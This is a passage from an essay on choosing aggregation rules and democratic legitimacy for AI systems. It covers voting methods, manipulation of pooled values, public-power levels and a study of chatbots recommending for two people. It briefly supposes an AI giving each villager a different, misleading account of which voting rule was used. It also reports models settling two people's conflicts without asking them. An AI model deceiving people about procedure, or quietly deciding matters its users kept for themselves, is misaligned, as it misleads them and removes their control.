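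Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would ask which system we mean. The people concerned might agree that a prayer app should avoid criticism, and that a general assistant should explain common criticisms when asked but not volunteer insults. If believers wouldn't accept any assistant that explained such criticisms, the negotiation would fail, and the outcome would depend on what happens without an agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues would look at particular situations, such as that of a young woman losing her faith. Even people who want a general ban might think it wiser to help her examine her doubts honestly than to protect her from them. If they thought the opposite, the map would support refusal.

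If there were many authorities, the rule would vary by place. Leibo and colleagues could accept refusal in one community and open criticism in another, which would avoid a worldwide fight. But the young woman might be in trouble if her community also governed the only AI she could use.

Under Kazeev and Phan's floor, if someone asks whether a religious text gets a date wrong, a competent model should tell her. If she asks whether God exists or whether a religion treats women fairly, the model should set out the reasonable views. Refusing openly would be honest but unhelpful, and quietly leaving out criticisms to please the majority would be dishonest. Where the law requires silence, Kazeev and Phan would have companies interpret the law as narrowly as possible and tell users about the restriction. If a government required the model to say that a religion was true, the company would have to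 violate the floor or leave the country.

In ordinary conditions, all five approaches could end up with some systems that criticise religion and some that don't. They differ on whether one person's objection to what another reads should count. Deep Democracy counts it in full, and a market counts it if the objector will pay. In a negotiation, it counts if she can get the others to accept it. Many authorities would let it count within a community, and the floor gives it no weight against the facts. John could leave such objections out of the ratings, much as one reply to Sen's paradox ignores Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude. But a fixed standard would then protect the 40%, and the ratings would decide only what that standard left open.

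## Who chooses the rules, and what would make the choice legitimate

Someone has to choose an aggregation rule, just as someone has to set a fixed standard. The villagers couldn't choose their rule by voting, because the result depended on how they counted that vote. They would need a rule for choosing the rule, then another for choosing that one, and so on without end, which philosophers call a regress.

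Sometimes a group's vote on how to make decisions will keep whichever rule it already uses. Suppose 60 of the 100 villagers want to decide things by simple majority and 40 want to require two-thirds. If the village already uses simple majorities, the 60 have enough votes to keep them. If it already requires two-thirds, the 60 are seven votes short of changing it. The village follows its own rule in both cases, so the vote can't show which rule it should have started with.

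People also tend to judge a rule by what it would give them. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of real elections in which voters preferred whichever rule helped their favourite candidate. Specialists in voting theory also disagree about which rule is best.

Designers who hope to leave such choices to society face the same regress. They have to impose some values before a democratic process can begin, and people still need a reason to accept its results. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) notes that another researcher calls this the "democratic imposition problem".

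### Picking the most consistent rule

Berker and colleagues try to choose a rule without asking anyone which rule they like. They start with the ballots and a list of acceptable rules, and then:

1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each rule to each group separately.
3. Measure how much the two resulting rankings disagree.
4. Repeat this with many random splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement.

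The idea is that a good rule should give similar results if different people from the same population had voted. For two rankings of the same options:

Disagreement = number of pairs in opposite orders + ½ × number of pairs tied in either ranking

Without the penalty for ties, a rule that declared every option equal would always look perfectly consistent.

We can try this on the village's field. My estimates for three rules are:

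| Rule | The whole village's choice | Average disagreement between halves, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | under 0.05 |
| Plurality | A | about 0.09 |
| Pairwise majority | A | about 1.7 |

The method picks Borda, so the village gets B. Pairwise majority does badly because A beats each rival by only two votes, and A often loses that lead in a random half of the village. The 49 who oppose A all rank it last, so when A loses its majority it falls from first place to last, which reverses the order of two of the three pairs.

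Berker and colleagues prove that their method for choosing a voting rule responds sensibly to some changes in the ballots. If every voter's ranking is reversed, the method picks the reverse of the rule it picked before, such as one that counts last places instead of first places. With enough ballots, it picks plurality when voters' first choices carry information but the rest of their rankings are effectively random. Any method that chooses rules by adding up voters' satisfaction with the results lacks this second property.

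Under this method, an option can also finish lower when some voters move it up their ballots, because the change may lead the method to pick a different rule. Even when each rule on the list would prevent this on its own, no method that treats voters equally and passes the upside-down test can always prevent it. It rarely happened in experiments with simulated and real ballots.

Berker's team also tested voting rules on 25 American city elections from 2008 to 2012, all of which used instant-runoff voting. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical rankings in both halves of every split they tried, but that rule varied between elections. In some elections, instant-runoff voting was the least consistent rule of all. These results support using different rules in different settings, but only if consistency is what people want from a rule.

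Consistency seems most useful when a small sample represents a large population, as when a few hundred annotators help train a chatbot used by millions. A less consistent rule would make the chatbot depend more on which annotators the company happened to hire.

The method would be much less useful if everyone in the world took part. Suppose a village of 100 million had the same proportions of opinion as the village of 100. A would beat B by about a million votes in each half, give or take a few thousand. Each of the three rules would almost always give the same ranking in both halves, so the method would no longer give the village any real reason to prefer B to A.

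Another problem is that the result depends on which rules are on the list of candidates. If somebody left Borda off the village's list, plurality would win and the village would get A. Berker and colleagues hope that a formal method would stop a powerful person, such as an incumbent seeking re-election, from changing the rules to suit herself. The method would make this harder if she had no say over the list. Berker and colleagues also treat the ballots as fixed, but people who knew about the method might vote differently to influence which rule it chose.

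### Voting on principles

People who can't agree on a complete rule may still agree on some principles for decisions, which voting theorists call axioms. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, examine a procedure called Voting by Axioms, which puts the principles in order and follows the first one that leaves only one possible outcome. The village might use this list:

1. If everyone ranks the same plan first, choose it.
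2. Never choose a plan that a third or more of the villagers rank last.
3. If one plan beats every other by majority, choose it.

The first principle doesn't apply. The second rules out A, which 49 people rank last, and C, which 51 people rank last, so the village chooses B. If the second and third principles swapped places, the village would choose A, so everyone could accept all three principles and still disagree about their order.

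Abramowitz and Mattei prove that a group can also use its principles to reach a decision that violates them. Suppose some villagers insist on the Borda rule for every decision, and others insist on a rule that counts majority victories. As a compromise, the village follows the second rule whenever one plan beats all the others, and Borda whenever none does. This combined rule is neither Borda nor the majority rule, so it breaks both groups' principles. Even when no plan beats all the others and the Borda winner is chosen, an official would be wrong to tell the Borda supporters that the village used their rule, because the village would have followed the other rule if the votes had produced a plan that beat all the others.

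This problem can arise only if people care about the procedure itself, not just about which outcome follows from which votes. Many people do, and an AI that gave each person a tailored explanation could easily mislead them. It might tell one villager that the village used Borda and another that it followed the majority, and both would accept the decision until they compared explanations.

Abramowitz and Mattei discuss a 2005 proposal by Franz Dietrich in which each person names the rule she thinks is right. The group applies all those rules to the same preferences and chooses the outcome that the most people's rules produce. Suppose 20 villagers name Borda, 20 name the utilitarian sum, 35 name pairwise majority and 25 name maximin. Borda and the utilitarian sum both lead to B, pairwise majority leads to A, and maximin leads to C, so B wins with 40, against 35 for A and 25 for C.

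This lets people disagree about the right rule without blocking a decision. But it counts their rules by plurality, so a villager who objects to plurality voting can object to this too. The villagers would also have to name their rules before seeing one another's preferences. Otherwise the 51 could all name a rule that leads to A.

### Agreement when a group begins

A group could instead agree unanimously on its rules when it forms. If everyone has consented, nobody can complain that others imposed the rules on her. Unanimous agreement is more plausible in Buchanan and Tullock's model because people don't yet know which side of later votes they will be on.

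Full agreement is out of reach for the whole world. Even if eight billion people decided independently and each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone accepted would be about 0.03%. People born later will also live under rules they never agreed to.

Founders often settle for less than unanimous agreement. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state legislature to agree to any change. The constitution that replaced them took effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it. Its adoption had not followed the existing rule, so Americans came to accept it for other reasons, including the chance to amend it later.

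None of these approaches fully escapes the regress. Someone still has to choose the list of rules for the consistency method, the order of the principles, and the founders who make the agreement. In practice, people have to begin with a rule that they can't completely justify by vote, so it's important that they can change it later. One safeguard would be to require two-thirds support before adopting a two-thirds rule. Otherwise, in a village of 100, a majority of 51 could adopt the rule, and 66 votes wouldn't be enough to repeal it.

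### What chatbots do when nobody chooses a rule

Chatbots already choose aggregation rules for people in small ways. Two friends might give a chatbot their ratings of five restaurants and ask where to eat, without saying how to combine the ratings. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, handle requests like this.

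One of the cases had these ratings:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person asking | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The utilitarian sum picks C and maximin picks D. Du created 600 such conflicts from random numbers and took another 600 from real people's film ratings. Each model saw every case with three different instructions about aggregation-rule authority:

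- Unspecified: the user just asked for a joint recommendation.
- Kept by the user: the model shouldn't decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and should consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices.
- Delegated: the model could choose any reasonable way to combine the preferences, and should briefly explain it.

When the instructions didn't say who had the authority to decide, GPT committed to one option in 93.3% of cases, Qwen in 96.1% and Claude in 97.9%. When the user kept that authority, GPT committed to an option once in 1,200 cases and the others never did. When the user delegated it, all three models always committed to one.

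The second result mostly shows that the models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to consult the user. When both people had the same favourite, with no conflict to settle, GPT still recommended it in 100% of cases, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%. The result for the unspecified condition is more worrying, because ordinary users rarely mention aggregation rules. In nearly all cases in that condition, the model settled a real conflict between two people without first asking them how to settle it.

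The models also settled these conflicts differently. This table shows how often each model's choice matched the sum's, as a share of the cases in which it chose an option:

| Model | Random ratings, unspecified | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, unspecified | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
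| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other choices matched maximin. With film ratings and unspecified authority, Claude sided with the less satisfied person nearly three-quarters of the time, while Qwen usually picked the highest total. Arithmetic mistakes don't explain these choices, because the models picked the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which rule to use.

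When given exactly the same prompt again, GPT changed its choice in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in about 20%. Two friends who delegate the decision may therefore get a different answer if they ask again, and it would be wrong to conclude that Claude has a maximin policy and Qwen a utilitarian one.

The test involved only pairs of people who had given films numerical ratings, and they weren't trying to choose a film together. Larger groups could bargain or change their minds, and might object to the model's choice.

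Asking the user also doesn't settle who should choose the rule when the user is one of the two people affected. In the example, the user rates D three points higher than C, while the other person rates C five points higher than D. If the chatbot asks only the user which rule to apply, she can get D by choosing maximin. Asking both people would be fairer, but the chatbot would then have to decide what to do if they disagreed.

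### Three sources of legitimacy

People on the losing side of a decision may accept it because of who took part, how the procedure was run, or how good the results are. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy, and a decision can have one without another.

Suppose a company needs a rule for how its chatbot responds to people who mention suicide. It could consult a representative group of the public but ask loaded questions and hide the count. It could have a few employees vote openly under a published procedure. Or it could let a doctor whose advice saves the most lives decide. The first has the right participants, the second has a sound procedure, and the third has the best results, but people could object to any of them.

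Results alone are a weak basis for authority when people disagree about what counts as a good result. If a chatbot refuses to discuss abortion, the claim that this produces good outcomes will persuade only people who share the company's view of what is good. Results matter more when there are facts to check, as with suicide prevention, because a rule that leads to more deaths is hard to defend no matter how many people approved it.

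In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) list three common defences of democracy that roughly fit this division. Democracy can distribute power in a way that respects people's moral equality, justify the use of power through open deliberation, and draw on the knowledge of many people instead of a few. They add that decisions will last only if the public and other affected groups accept the process as legitimate. That is true, but people may also accept a rigged process because they don't know it is rigged.

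### What a rule-setter can rig

For Baum, manipulation means any action that changes society's combined values in a way that suits whoever takes the action. It can happen while people are designing a system or after the system is running, and can target any of the three decisions he identified earlier:

| | During design | After the system is running |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | include only allies | kill rivals |
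| Measurement | ask loaded questions | force rivals to adopt your culture |
| Aggregation | gerrymander | none |

Small changes in who gets a vote can change the result. If a rule-setter excluded three of the 51 villagers who favour A, perhaps because they rent their homes, B would win by 49 votes to 48. A loaded question can also change the result. More people might agree that a chatbot should "protect believers from insults" than that it should "refuse to explain criticisms of religion", even if the company planned to treat both answers as support for the same rule.

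Gerrymandering means drawing the boundaries of groups to change who wins. Suppose 15 people vote in three districts of five. Nine support X and six support Y. If one district contains five supporters of X, and each of the others contains two supporters of X and three of Y, Y wins two of the three districts with 40% of the vote. A company that combined its users' opinions by region or language could also change the result by choosing how to group them.

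The most extreme entry in the table is killing rivals. If an AI follows the combined values of everyone alive, someone could bias it by murdering people who disagree, and the AI's design might encourage such murders. Baum points out that past genocides have already had this effect. An AI that counted everyone alive today equally would give Indigenous peoples less influence because colonisers killed so many of their ancestors.

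Not every action that fits his definition is wrong. Teaching philosophy, for example, changes people's values, but he thinks people should encourage it. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. He argues that the standard can't come from society's combined values, because the standard affects what those values will be. Designers need a separate ethical standard or an approach that doesn't rely on combining people's values.

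This supports part of Kazeev and Phan's case for a floor that public opinion can't lower. But someone has to write that floor, and she could write it to exclude her opponents. A more modest protection would be to have one body decide who takes part, another write the questions, and a third count the answers, with all three publishing their methods before anyone votes. A rule-setter would then have to corrupt several bodies without knowing exactly which change would help her.

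### How much power the public has

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for how much power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process, partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They illustrate it with rules about how AI systems may persuade people:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | the company, or another authority, writes the rules alone |
| 1 | the public makes recommendations, which the authority interprets as it likes |
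| 2 | the public writes usable rules, which take effect unless the authority rejects or changes them by a method it set in advance |
| 3 | the public's rules are binding, provided they are feasible |
| 4 | certain events, such as a planned release, automatically start a binding process |
| 5 | democratic bodies also decide when and how to use these processes |

They say Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. Meta's Community Forums are also at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, is at level 4 for individual posts but level 1 for its broader policy advice.

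The Oversight Board shows that the level alone isn't enough to judge a process. Its decisions on posts are binding, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess other qualities, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can legally and technically bind itself to the results. These qualities matter because a company that moved a badly run process up to level 3 would be committing itself to bad decisions.

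A company could use different levels for different domains, such as level 2 for releasing models and level 4 for the document that governs their behaviour. It could also make a decision binding for only two years. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for transferring power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out and its effects are large enough to justify the cost. By those tests, each user could still choose a chatbot's tone, but the decision to release a dangerous model could not be left to individual users.

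The scale doesn't determine which aggregation rule the public should use. A level 3 process could use majority voting, Borda or unanimity, and each might produce a different binding decision. Only level 5 gives people continuing control over the procedure, and even then the original authority normally has to agree to the first transfer of power.

### Decisions throughout a model's development

Most public trials have dealt with how a finished chatbot should behave. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should also have a say in earlier decisions, and match these to problems that voting theorists already study:

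| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a use | which tests the system must pass, and how well | elect a set of tests; take the median for each required score |
| Collecting data | the mix of sources | divide the dataset in line with people's preferences |
| Labelling data | what to do when annotators disagree | take a vote, or keep the full spread of answers |
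| Choosing the model's architecture | how to balance accuracy, energy use and ease of explanation | elect one option, or let groups veto the worst ones |
| Setting the model's values | which principles to include | elect a set of principles, as voters elect a committee |
| Running the system | which sources it may draw on | divide the sources proportionally, with vetoes |

The median limits the influence of extreme answers. Suppose five groups each propose the highest error rate they would accept from a medical chatbot: 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The median is 3% and the average is 6.2%. If the last group changed its answer to 100%, the average would rise to 22.2%, but the median would stay at 3%.

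Some of these decisions are highly technical, and Bachmann and colleagues recognise that developers could use this as an excuse to ignore the public. Most people have no opinion on how many examples a model should process at a time, but they may care how much electricity its training uses. The public could set limits on energy use and let engineers choose among the designs that meet them.

Bachmann and colleagues also suggest ways to check whether public input makes a difference. An auditor could compare a system's answers with and without a group's stated preferences, and count how often taking part gave the group a worse answer. The auditor could also check whether everyone would have preferred the answer the system gives when it ignores their input.

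The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it on real people. It also leaves open who should take part at each stage and how much weight they should have. It says people should settle those questions democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts, but somebody would still have to choose the council.

### Companies, states and assemblies

OpenAI said in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. Its arrangements give the public much less power. Altman has said that he and the board ultimately decide the model spec, and in the company's 2025 survey its staff could reject any change the participants wanted. These arrangements are at level 1 on Ovadya's scale, and to reach level 2 OpenAI would have to let the public write complete rules and commit in advance to how it could reject them.

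Ovadya and colleagues argue that AI companies understand their systems better than governments do and can act faster. They also oppose giving governments sole control of AI, because some governments are undemocratic and AI crosses borders. But a company's leaders answer to its owners more than to the people its products affect.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed a citizens' council on the constitutions that companies write for their models, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed a global assembly. My comparison of these two kinds of body with companies and states is:

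| | Mandate | Binding force | Enforcement | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | ownership | complete, for its own models, within the law | control of the software | owners and executives serve themselves |
| Democratic state | elections | law, mostly within its borders | courts and fines | companies lobby, or the ruling party entrenches itself |
| Citizens' council on model constitutions | depends on how people select its members | none unless a company or a law grants it | a contract or a law | whoever pays for it or writes its briefings |
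| Global assembly | potentially the widest, if members come from everywhere | none over states unless they agree | states and companies would have to carry out its decisions | governments or sponsors control its membership or agenda |

The council would be easier to try. A company could give it level 2 powers over one part of a constitution, such as the part on how a model discusses religion. The council's text might take effect after 60 days unless the company rejected it and published a reason drawn from a list agreed in advance. The company would keep control in an emergency but could no longer quietly ignore a recommendation.

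A small council selected by lottery might misrepresent the public by chance. If 45% of people hold a view, its supporters have about a 13% chance of being a majority on a randomly chosen council of 100, and less than a 0.1% chance on a council of 1,000. Requiring 60 votes out of 100 lowers the chance that they have enough votes to win to about 0.2%. This is probably cheaper than recruiting another 900 people, but it also makes the existing rule harder to change.

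A global assembly would be better suited to questions that affect people everywhere, such as limits on systems that could cause worldwide harm. It would have the strongest claim to speak for people outside the few countries where the leading companies are based. But without an army, a court or control of the software, it would depend on the cooperation of the organisations it was trying to restrain.

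National law could make either body's decisions binding on companies in that country. The legislature would then decide how much power to give the body, and could take that power back after the next election. A company that created the council voluntarily could abolish it even sooner. So companies and states would keep much of the authority to choose the rules, even if members of the public wrote them.
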